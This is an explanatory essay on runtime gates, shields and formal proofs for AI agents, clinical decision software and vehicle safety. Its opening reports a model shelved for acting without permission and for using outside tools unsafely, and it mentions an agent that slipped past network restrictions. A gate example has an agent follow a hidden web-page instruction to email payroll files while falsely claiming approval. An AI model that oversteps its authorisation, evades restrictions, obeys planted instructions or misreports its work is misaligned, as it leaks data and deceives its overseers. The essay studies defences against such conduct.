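A new generation of a model can also be worse than the last. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It shelved the release in September, after the tests in which the model did worse than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (full quotation in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model carried on without permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

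Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the same model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult to find. The difficulty is easy to understand, because a model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. (The agent that slipped past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.)

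An outside check eases this trade-off, since an agent can be as persistent as it likes if it can take only permitted actions. It would have caught some of Astra's faults, because a program can refuse a tool that isn't on the user's list and compare the agent's account of its work with a log. But if a user asks an agent to "tidy up my inbox", no list settles whether that includes deleting ten-year-old messages from a relative.

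### Shielding

Some actions break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Shielding blocks these actions too. A shield is a runtime monitor, computed from a formal rule, that permits only actions after which the agent can still keep the rule.

To compute one, an engineer describes the states the system can be in, the actions available in each, and everything that might happen next. A program starts with all the states in which the rule is unbroken. It removes any state where every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out:

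W₀ = the states in which the rule is unbroken

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in Wₖ

The agent can follow the rule indefinitely from any remaining state. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is one of these.

Suppose an agent that buys office supplies must pay for every order by the end of the month from a fixed budget. It has £300 left, owes nothing, and proposes to order £400 of paper on credit. The agent could never pay the bill, but a check on this action alone would allow the order because no money leaves the account today. The calculation keeps only the states in which the agent owes no more than it has left, so the shield blocks the order. It would allow an order for £200 and then block another for £150, which would bring the debt to £350. On the last day of the month, the only permitted action is to pay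 any outstanding bills. If the agent does nothing, the shield has to pay them itself, much as the backup controller braked for the warehouse cart.

A shield depends on an accurate model of what can happen next. A budget is easy to model, but nobody can list every state of the internet or every reply an email might receive. Checks on language-model agents therefore usually assess one action at a time, using a few recorded facts about what came before.

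### An agent that may email only public files

Language-model agents act through tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and specify its inputs, such as a file to attach and its recipient. A program can check such a request without understanding the rest of the agent's text. Engineers can write the rules in a policy language, a small formal language for stating who may do what. Amazon's Cedar is one example.

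Take a company with this rule for its agent:

allow send(file, recipient) only if label(file) = public and recipient is on the approved list

A customer asks for the current prices. The agent proposes to email her the price list, and the checking program, or gate, holds the request while it looks up two facts. The file is labeled "public" and the customer is on the list, so the gate allows the email.

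Later the agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address. The agent tries to send the file and says that the finance director has approved it. The gate ignores that claim and blocks the transfer because the file's label is "confidential" and the address isn't on the list.

This tool is guaranteed never to send a file unless its recorded label is "public" and the recipient is on the list. The guarantee holds for any number of requests, whatever the agent's reasons, but only if the agent cannot change labels, add people to the list, or send data another way, such as by pasting the payroll figures into an email. If the agent can create files, a copy of the payroll file must not start out labeled "public". Giving everything the agent writes the most restrictive label of anything it has read would close this gap, but after opening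 one confidential file, the agent could no longer write to a customer at all.

Suppose a clerk saves the payroll file in a folder that automatically labels every file "public". An approved customer asks for "the latest figures", and the agent picks the payroll file by mistake. The gate checks that the file is labeled "public" and that the customer is on the list. Both checks pass, so it sends her everyone's salary, and the log shows full compliance. A proof that the gate applies its rule correctly would still be valid, as with the misconfigured firewall.

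If one in 1,000 files labeled "public" is actually confidential, an agent that sends 5,000 of them will leak about five. The company can estimate that error rate by having people inspect a random sample. So the guarantee about confidential information depends on a statistical test of the labels, though the guarantee about the gate does not.

Missing labels are easier to handle than false ones. "Send only if the label is public" blocks an unlabelled file, while "never send if the label is confidential" lets it through. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) therefore prefer the first form for rules about consent and authorisation in *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into gates. Without a gate, agents handle missing facts badly. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), each model violated the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases where it lacked the facts needed to apply it.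 A gate that can look up the missing facts would help in such cases, but not with the clerk's false label.

### What the gates cost in completed work

A test of a gate has to measure completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that refused every action would have no violations. Yu and colleagues tested their gate with an open 26-billion-parameter model working as an airline's customer-service agent. Among calls that changed a booking or other record, the share that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it, and the agent completed tasks more consistently. The 66.3% figure drops to 36.8% on a looser reading of when a customer has to confirm a change. In a similar test for a shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The gate applies its rules exactly, so the remaining violations must come from parts of the policy that its rules missed or misstated.

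When a gate refuses an action, it returns the rule the agent broke, so the agent can try another way. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of a cheaper agent's failures were silent, meaning the agent left the records in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. Four hand-written gates raised that agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a newer one would make fewer of the mistakes that the gates caught.

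Attacks are a harder test. Yu and colleagues used a set of banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. They compared their gate with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes new rules for each task:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
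| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

One system's developers ran the comparison, and it covers only 16 ordinary tasks, too few to establish a difference between the two systems in the last column. The NOMOS gate blocks payments to any account that the user hasn't named or paid before. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number appears only in that file, where an attacker could have changed it, so the gate blocks the genuine bill along with the fake one. In eight of 288 attacks, the agent paid the wrong person, and the gate allowed it because the policy permits payments to anyone the user has paid before.

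On another set of tasks, in the workplace messaging app Slack, repairing one faulty rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Few companies would keep an agent that completes so few tasks, so a vendor that reports only the drop in attacks omits the figure buyers most need, the completion rate.

A trained guard, a second model that judges each proposed action, can apply rules that nobody has formalised. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* reduced forbidden actions from 13–15% to about 8%. This result isn't directly comparable with the NOMOS figures because the tasks were different, but about 8% is still high for a component whose only job is to prevent forbidden actions.

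### The Rocq proofs about governed workflows

The benchmarks measure particular gates on particular tasks. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) tries to prove that an AI workflow can never act without passing through its checks. The work comes from Mashin, which makes the workflow system. It contains 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines of Rocq, with no step left unproved.

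In the mathematical model, a program can compute, but it can act on the world only by issuing one of 14 kinds of request, such as a call to a language model or to a website. A wrapper runs four checks on each request, carries it out if they all pass, and then records it. If a check fails, the program goes into an endless loop and does nothing more. The main theorem is that every program run through the wrapper satisfies a condition called gov_safe, whatever the language model replies. The theorem also applies to programs that call other programs, to any depth.

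The definition of gov_safe uses a flag that starts as false and becomes true after any check, whatever the answer. The program may act on the world only while the flag is true, but nothing ever sets it back to false. A system that ran one check, got the answer "no" and then emailed payroll files all day would therefore satisfy the condition.

McCann's wrapper, by contrast, is built to check every request and stop at a refusal, and a separate theorem shows that a refused request has no effect on the world. These two facts provide more of the useful guarantee than the main theorem does, but neither concerns the content of the policy. For the email rule, the proofs would show that the gate always looks up the label, but not that the label is correct.

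*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) also proves that if every check passes, a program produces the same result as it would without the wrapper, so the checks don't interfere with permitted work. The theorem doesn't cover runs in which a check fails, and an agent could still lose most of its tasks to refusals.

There is also a gap between the model and the product, which is separate software written in the programming language Elixir. To connect the two, McCann wrote a specification of how the product should decide on requests and compared decisions on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug. Two parts of the system used different names for the same permission, so the product refused a command it should have allowed. After the bug was fixed, there were no disagreements. However, the paper is inconsistent about what was tested.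 The main text describes tests of the running product, but the limitations section says the tests used a reference interpreter and not the product directly. If the second account is correct, the tests are much weaker evidence about the product.

This is weaker evidence than seL4's proof, which covers the kernel's actual C code, although McCann calls the standard the same. The Rocq files are public, so anyone can confirm that the proofs are valid. An independent reviewer would do better to examine the definitions and test the deployed product.

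### Rules about actions, intentions and effects

Rhodes and Singer roughly estimate how many written rules a gate could ever enforce. They asked three language models whether an AI assistant could obey or break each of 1,003 rules in a single response or tool call. A majority of the models said yes for 49% of the rules. The share was 68% for the AI companies' own documents, but only 25% for financial conduct rules, which mostly place duties on firms. For example, an agent can't break a bank's duty to supervise its staff by sending one email. Even for rules where the majority said yes, judging compliance often required a language model, so ordinary software could check an even smaller share.

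Most rules have a part that a program can check at the moment of action and a part that it can't:

| Rule | What a program can check before the action | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Email only public files to approved people | The recorded label and the list | Whether the label is right |
| Spend no more than £1,000 a month | The price and the running total | Whether the purchases were sensible |
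| Get consent before deleting anything | A recorded "yes" to this deletion | Whether the user understood what would go |
| Report your work honestly | Whether the report matches the log | Whether an omission is meant to mislead |
| Do not discriminate between loan applicants | Whether the agent uses a forbidden fact, such as religion | Whether outcomes differ between groups over thousands of decisions |

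A gate that checks an agent's actions cannot enforce rules about its intentions, because different intentions can lead to the same action. One agent may recommend an expensive savings account because it suits the customer, and another because sales earned it rewards in training, but the gate receives the same request from both. For these rules, a company has to rely on how the developer trained the model, and a regulator has to rely on behavioural tests and whatever evidence researchers can find inside the model.

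The gate can enforce only some rules about long-run effects. If the harm is a running total, such as money spent or the number of customer records opened, the gate can keep count and refuse the action that would exceed the limit. It can't catch discrimination this way, because a pattern of loan refusals can be discriminatory even if no single refusal is wrong. But if the gate logs every decision, an auditor can compare groups afterwards. A rule that an agent must not leave its users worse off is even harder to enforce, because someone has to collect evidence of what happens to those users months later.

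## What can be checked in medical decision support

A gate can hold an AI agent to a spending limit because the limit is a number and the account balance is on file. Some prescribing rules are just as definite. Doctors prescribe apixaban to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to prevent blood clots that can cause strokes. The US label sets the usual dose at 5 mg twice a day, but lowers it to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys.

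Take a woman of 82 who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2. She meets two of the conditions, so she should get 2.5 mg. Software that recommends this dose goes through several steps, and a machine can check part of each:

| Step | What a machine can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Whether each value has a date, a unit and a plausible size | Whether she has lost weight since |
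| Choosing the guideline | Whether it covers the recorded diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Applying the rule | Whether the program follows the formal rule for every possible patient | Whether the formal rule means what its authors meant |
| Doing the arithmetic | Every sum and conversion, against the formula | Whether the formula suits this patient |
| Weighing her wishes | Whether someone recorded a conversation and a decision | Whether she understood the risks, or fears a stroke more than a bleed |

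Applying the rule is the easiest step to verify. The three true-or-false conditions can combine in eight ways, four of which call for the lower dose. A solver can confirm that the program handles every age, weight and creatinine level correctly, including a weight of exactly 60 kg.

Mistakes in the record are harder to catch. If it still lists her weight from two years ago, 63 kg, the program recommends 5 mg, and every proof about the program remains valid. Wrong units are easier to catch. A European laboratory would report her creatinine as 106 micromoles per litre. Misread as 106 mg/dL, this would indicate kidney failure, but a simple range check would reject such an extreme value. The diagnosis must also be recorded correctly, because the label gives a different dosing schedule for a clot in the leg.

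### What formalising guidelines turned up

The apixaban rule fits in a sentence, but many guidelines involve dozens of decisions over days or years. Computer scientists have designed several languages for writing them as programs. GLIF is fairly informal, while PROforma and Asbru are more precise. In Asbru, a guideline is written as a hierarchy of plans, each with goals, time limits and conditions for starting and stopping.

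*Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) reports what they describe as the first attempt to verify medical protocols with mathematical rigour. They formalised two respected guidelines, an American one for jaundice in newborn babies and a Dutch one for type 2 diabetes, and found 17 problems in the first and 44 in the second. Most were gaps. For example, the jaundice guideline warns of a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, without defining "rapid". It also contradicts itself by telling doctors to test babies who have jaundice in their first 24 hours, although it covers only healthy newborns and does not count those babies as healthy.

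The team found all these problems while translating the text into Asbru, before trying to prove anything. It then used the theorem prover KIV to prove, among other properties, that intensive light therapy lowers bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dL within four to six hours. The proof took more than a thousand steps, but it gives no evidence that light lowers bilirubin. The formal plan stops the therapy if bilirubin is not falling fast enough, so the level must have fallen in any baby still receiving it.

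A failed attempt to prove that the guideline meets a separate quality standard was more informative. The standard allows at most one bilirubin test after light therapy ends, but the guideline permits two if doctors then observe the baby for more than 24 hours. The proof succeeded once the team added three assumptions, including a limit of 24 hours on observation. Medical experts judged that the assumptions hold for most newborns. Guideline developers could publish such assumptions so that doctors know when following the guideline may break the standard.

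Three experts also reviewed a selection of the problems. They rated most of those in the jaundice guideline as minor, but about half of those in the diabetes guideline as very serious. The whole exercise took more than a person-year.

### Checking a language model's clinical reasoning

Language models can now do much of the translation of clinical guidelines into logic, but they make many mistakes. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 translate 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the heart and kidneys. One author, trained in medicine and data science, audited 565 of the rules it produced and found 80.1% of them exactly right.

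In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had lost the context. A recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for everyone, because the sentence itself did not mention diabetes. Another 23 misidentified a drug or other term, and 14 distorted a condition, for example by reversing "less than" and "more than".

After people had corrected the rules, the solver Z3 compared them in pairs. In 37 pairs, the rules gave conflicting instructions for exactly the same patients, such as continuing and stopping the drug for patients on dialysis. Another 2,442 conflicts affected only patients who met both rules' conditions. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetics with moderately weak kidneys, and another forbids it for anyone with symptoms of low blood pressure.

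Xie and Du conclude that guidelines for single diseases are inadequate for patients who have several. The count of conflicts probably exaggerates the problem. Most doctors would read a ban as an exception to the recommendation it conflicts with, and a single ban that overlaps with 50 recommendations counts as 50 conflicts. Medical societies should look first at the 37 direct contradictions.

Without human correction, the system found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 226 pairs, and 83% of the conflicts it reported were real. GPT-5 without a solver found 19%. But the test pairs came from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts that the system had missed altogether.

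A solver can also check what a model writes about a particular patient. A radiology report contains findings, which describe the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had seven models draft reports on chest X-rays from five collections. A language model turned the findings into facts, treating anything unmentioned as absent. The solver Z3 then checked whether each diagnosis followed from these facts and a set of medical rules, which GPT-5.2 had drafted and clinicians had revised. A filter removed any diagnosis that did not follow.

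On the two collections with known diagnoses, the filter raised every model's precision, the share of its diagnoses that were correct. It also removed some correct diagnoses. On one collection, MedGemma-27B's precision rose 17.8 percentage points, while its recall, the share of diseases present that it reported, fell 3.3 points. On the other, Lingshu-7B's precision rose only 0.3 points and its recall fell 9.2 points. Few hospitals would accept the second trade-off, since a missed diagnosis is often worse than a false alarm that a radiologist can dismiss.

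The filter cannot catch a mistake about the image. If a model misses a tumour, both parts of the report omit it, so the report is still consistent. The translation seems more reliable than Xie and Du's, perhaps because findings are simpler than guidelines. Experts inspected 100 translations and found no errors, which suggests the error rate is below about 3%.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that gives advice based on guidelines. Its logic has four values (true, false, conflicting and unknown), so a missing kidney test stays unknown instead of counting as normal. In one constructed example, a 52-year-old man has chest tightness and a normal blood test for heart damage, but he has a sore calf and has just taken a 13-hour flight. The normal result does not cancel the guidance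 about a clot in the lung.

VerClin also puts dangerous possibilities near the top. It gives each matching guideline a score of

1 + priority rank + match rank

where priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and the match from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Lower scores come first. A critical guideline with a weak match scores 3 and so comes before a low-priority one with a strong match, which scores 4.

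On 1,000 difficult health conversations, VerClin scored 50.4%, compared with 45.7% for a simpler system that gave GPT-5.2 the five most relevant guideline passages. It led by 74.4% to 69.9% on 525 clinicians' conversations, and the two tied on a third set of 211 cases. But GPT-5.2 writes VerClin's final answer, and no component checks that the answer follows the guidelines. Fan and colleagues drew the guidelines from benchmark material and corrected the system using its failures on the benchmarks they tested. They acknowledge that the scores do not show how well VerClin would handle unfamiliar cases.

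None of these three studies measured what happened to patients.

### Proofs about pumps and insulin

Software that delivers a drug can harm a patient before a doctor can review what it does, so engineers have good reason to verify it. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team built software for a painkiller pump from a reference design by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The team modelled the design as a state machine with clocks and used model checking to show that it met safety requirements, such as giving no extra dose while the pump tests itself at start-up. They then used a tool to generate code from the model and ran the code on a real pump.

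The team relied on tests to show that the running code matched the model. The requirements could also be incomplete, like the published pump requirements that permitted an overdose.

In a closed-loop insulin system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the pump. Proving that glucose stays in a safe range requires a world model that includes the patient's body. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) attempted such a proof in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, for a controller that switches between preset insulin rates every five minutes. Using a simplified version of a standard model of how the body handles glucose and insulin, they verified that glucose would stay in a safe range through a 12-hour night, or 144 decisions.

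A controller is easiest to verify for overnight use because the patient is usually neither eating nor exercising. An infection or a blocked tube could still make the patient's body respond in a way the model does not include. The proof is useful for finding bad controllers before anyone wears one, but the maker still needs a trial with real patients to check whether the model fits them.

### Whether explanations help clinicians judge advice

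When software only advises, a clinician is supposed to catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, makes this less likely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

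*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice, as many people hope. In this randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Half of the clinicians saw explanations, which were coloured maps of the image areas that had influenced the AI.

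| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI predictions | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased AI predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, a gain small enough to be due to chance. This is a serious problem for any rule that treats an explanation as a safeguard in itself.

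A coloured map is a poor explanation, though, because it does not show the clinician why an area matters. The apixaban program could show the actual reasons for its recommendation, such as "aged 82, weighs 58 kg, two of three conditions met", and a doctor could check them in seconds by looking at the patient and the scales. Researchers could test whether such explanations work better by giving doctors recommendations based on an out-of-date weight and counting how many notice.

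### What the FDA and the EU require

US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and the exemption depends partly on whether a clinician can review the advice. As Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
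3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA explained how it reads these criteria in nonbinding guidance it reissued on 29 January 2026. It counts a single glucose test as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device. The third criterion ordinarily calls for a list of options instead of a single instruction. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

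The apixaban program would probably qualify for this leniency if it showed its rule and the patient's data. So the FDA may require no evidence for the software that is easiest to verify. A hospital that buys the program could still ask for a proof that it applies the dose rule correctly, which would cost the vendor little.

Time pressure can remove the exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains that automation bias increases when clinicians must act urgently. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records may therefore escape regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA also recommends describing the underlying sources in plain language and avoiding information overload. A proof thousands of lines long would not help the clinician, who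 needs to see the rule and the facts.

Law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not clarify which decisions are time-critical and that the guidance does not address AI. Language models do not fit the fourth criterion well, because a clinician who reviews a model's stated reasoning may not be reviewing what produced the recommendation. The FDA could require that the advice follow from the stated facts and rule, and a solver could check this when the rule is precise.

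AI that reads scans counts as a medical device no matter how well it explains its results. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has let makers of AI-enabled devices seek advance authorisation for planned changes if they specify what they will change and how they will test it. Proofs would fit well into such plans. For instance, a maker could promise to prove again after every update that the software still enforces its dose limit.

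AI-enabled medical devices must satisfy both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, devices that need outside certification automatically count as high-risk under the Act, and only a narrow group that makers can certify themselves may avoid that classification. Device makers had lobbied for a single set of rules, but the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave machinery makers relief from double assessment and left medical devices out. DIGITALEUROPE objects to this omission in *AI omnibus* (2026).

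Medical device makers got more time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The rules may change again before then, because a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device regulations the main regime for medical AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, whether makers face double compliance will probably depend on that proposal.

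### Where clinical evidence is still needed

A proof that a program always applies the apixaban rule does not show that apixaban prevents strokes, which only a trial could establish. The main trial followed 18,201 patients with atrial fibrillation and found about a fifth fewer strokes and related clots with apixaban than with warfarin, an older drug. The trial used the same three conditions to decide who got the lower dose, so its results apply to the rule the program follows.

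Researchers still have to test whether doctors prescribe better with the program than without it. Suppose one patient in ten currently gets the wrong dose and the program halves that rate. A trial with about 430 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the program also cut strokes from 1.5% a year to 1.35%, detecting that reduction in a one-year trial would take nearly 100,000 patients in each group.

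A regulator could reasonably accept the smaller trial for a simple program like this. The drug trial shows that the treatment helps, the proof shows that the program follows the dosing rule, and the smaller trial would show whether patients end up with the right dose. But when a language model plans treatment for someone with four illnesses, there may be no trial of that combination of drugs and no agreed rule to check the plan against, so the model's maker would have to measure what happens to the patients.

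## Whether models of the physical world are accurate enough for vehicles and aircraft

The proof about overnight insulin depended on a model of the patient's body, and nobody can describe a body exactly. Engineers know much more about how a car brakes or an aircraft turns, so vehicles are a good place to look for useful proofs about the physical world, if such proofs are possible. Advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether a model of the world can ever be good enough.

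### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee covers only a simplified description of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified the design of its landing software, but they had no proof about the landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer.

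Nora Ammann, whom ARIA later put in charge of its programme, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, and doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can include a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can allow for uncertainty about a quantity by using a range wide enough to include its true value.

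This is a good answer as long as the range includes the true value, which has to be checked by measurement. Wide ranges also make a system less useful. The warehouse cart, for example, had to stop much more often once it allowed for people who might walk towards it.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions. He argues that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require knowing far more about that person's cells than biologists can measure. Ammann replies that a useful guarantee needs less than a full prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could get it through the surface of a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that biology is anywhere near ready for such proofs. In his talk *Formal Verification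 is Overrated*, he compares what they require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann's approach is much easier to apply to traffic. If a car leaves enough room for the hardest braking possible, it doesn't need a model of why the driver ahead might brake.

Dickson also objects that any guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a backup controller can always take over, because the verifier then only has to check a step or two ahead.

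Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a car is running the verified software, but a mechanic would still have to check that its brake pads are as thick as the proof assumes.

Ammann says her approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, but is less suitable where a lot depends on what individual people do. Driving is a hard case because, although the physics of braking is well understood, a lot also depends on what other drivers do.

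### How failed assumptions limit a guarantee

Let A mean that every assumption behind a proof holds during a trip. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given A) + P(not A)

Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million per trip when its assumptions hold, but the assumptions fail on one trip in 1,000. The overall probability of harm per trip is then at most 0.000001 + 0.001, or 0.001001. Making the proof's limit a thousand times stricter would lower this bound only to 0.001000001, while halving the rate at which the assumptions fail would lower it to 0.000501.

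The bound is pessimistic because a failed assumption often does no damage. If only one such failure in 100 leads to harm, the real risk is about 10⁻⁵. But that fraction has to come from experience or tests, because the proof doesn't cover what happens when its assumptions fail.

A runtime monitor can also help. If it detects 99% of the failures in time for a safe stop, the other 1% add 10⁻⁵ to the bound, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 90 times lower than before, with no change to the proof about normal operation.

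### The minimum following distance

The best-known attempt to prove things about driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, developed it as an alternative to judging safety by counting miles driven. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human record at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and the count would start again whenever the developer changed the planning software. They don't think simulation avoids the problem, because new software might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't include.

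RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. These are meant to ensure that a car won't cause a crash, but other cars can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS considers the worst case it regards as reasonable, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes no harder than the minimum it can be relied on to manage. To avoid a collision, it needs a distance of at least

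d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b its minimum braking and B the front car's maximum braking. (If the result is negative, d is zero.) The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops.

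In one example, two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The formula gives a minimum safe following distance of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres.

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, it must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that it always has room to do so. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper proves that cars following the rule never collide along the lane, and extends the proof to compiled code.

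Now suppose the front car has better tyres and can brake at 10 m/s². The safe distance becomes 45.4 metres, so a car that keeps the proved distance is 5 metres too close. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

But the worst case also requires the rear car to speed up before it reacts and then brake gently. If it holds its speed and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 15 metres, even behind the car with better tyres. The formula's margins can therefore compensate for some failures of its assumptions.

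Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A car can't determine how hard the one in front can brake, and assuming a higher figure makes the proof cover more cases but also makes the car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the car would treat everything ahead as stationary and leave a gap of 65.4 metres, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the figures. This is sensible because engineers can prove the formula but have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept from cars that brake unusually well.

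### Cameras and perception contracts

RSS takes the distance to the car in front as given. In many vehicles a neural network estimates it from a camera image, and the network may be wrong. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois handles this with a perception contract, a stated limit on how wrong the network can be. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the contract to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 mph below the limit. Similarly, if the network never overstates the gap by more than 3 metres, the rear car in the example is safe when the estimated gap is at least 43.4 metres.

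Formally, a contract gives a set of allowed readings M(x) for every true state x of the vehicle. It has to meet two conditions:

- In every state and all the weather and lighting covered, the network's reading falls within M(x). This is called conformance.
- The vehicle stays safe whichever of the allowed readings its controller receives.

Engineers can prove the second condition from the physics of the vehicle, but they have to test the first because nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like in all lighting conditions.

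Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied perception contracts to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The researchers varied the daylight's brightness and the sun's angle. Their program built a contract from sampled images and calculated everywhere the aircraft might go. When some of those paths left the safe approach, the program split up the starting positions, removed the most troublesome lighting conditions and repeated the process.

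After 12 rounds, the program found conditions under which the aircraft provably stays on the approach if the contract holds. All 30 simulated landings in those conditions were safe, while eight of ten in the excluded conditions were unsafe. The program also excluded some lighting close to the ideal, where glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The researchers had not expected this.

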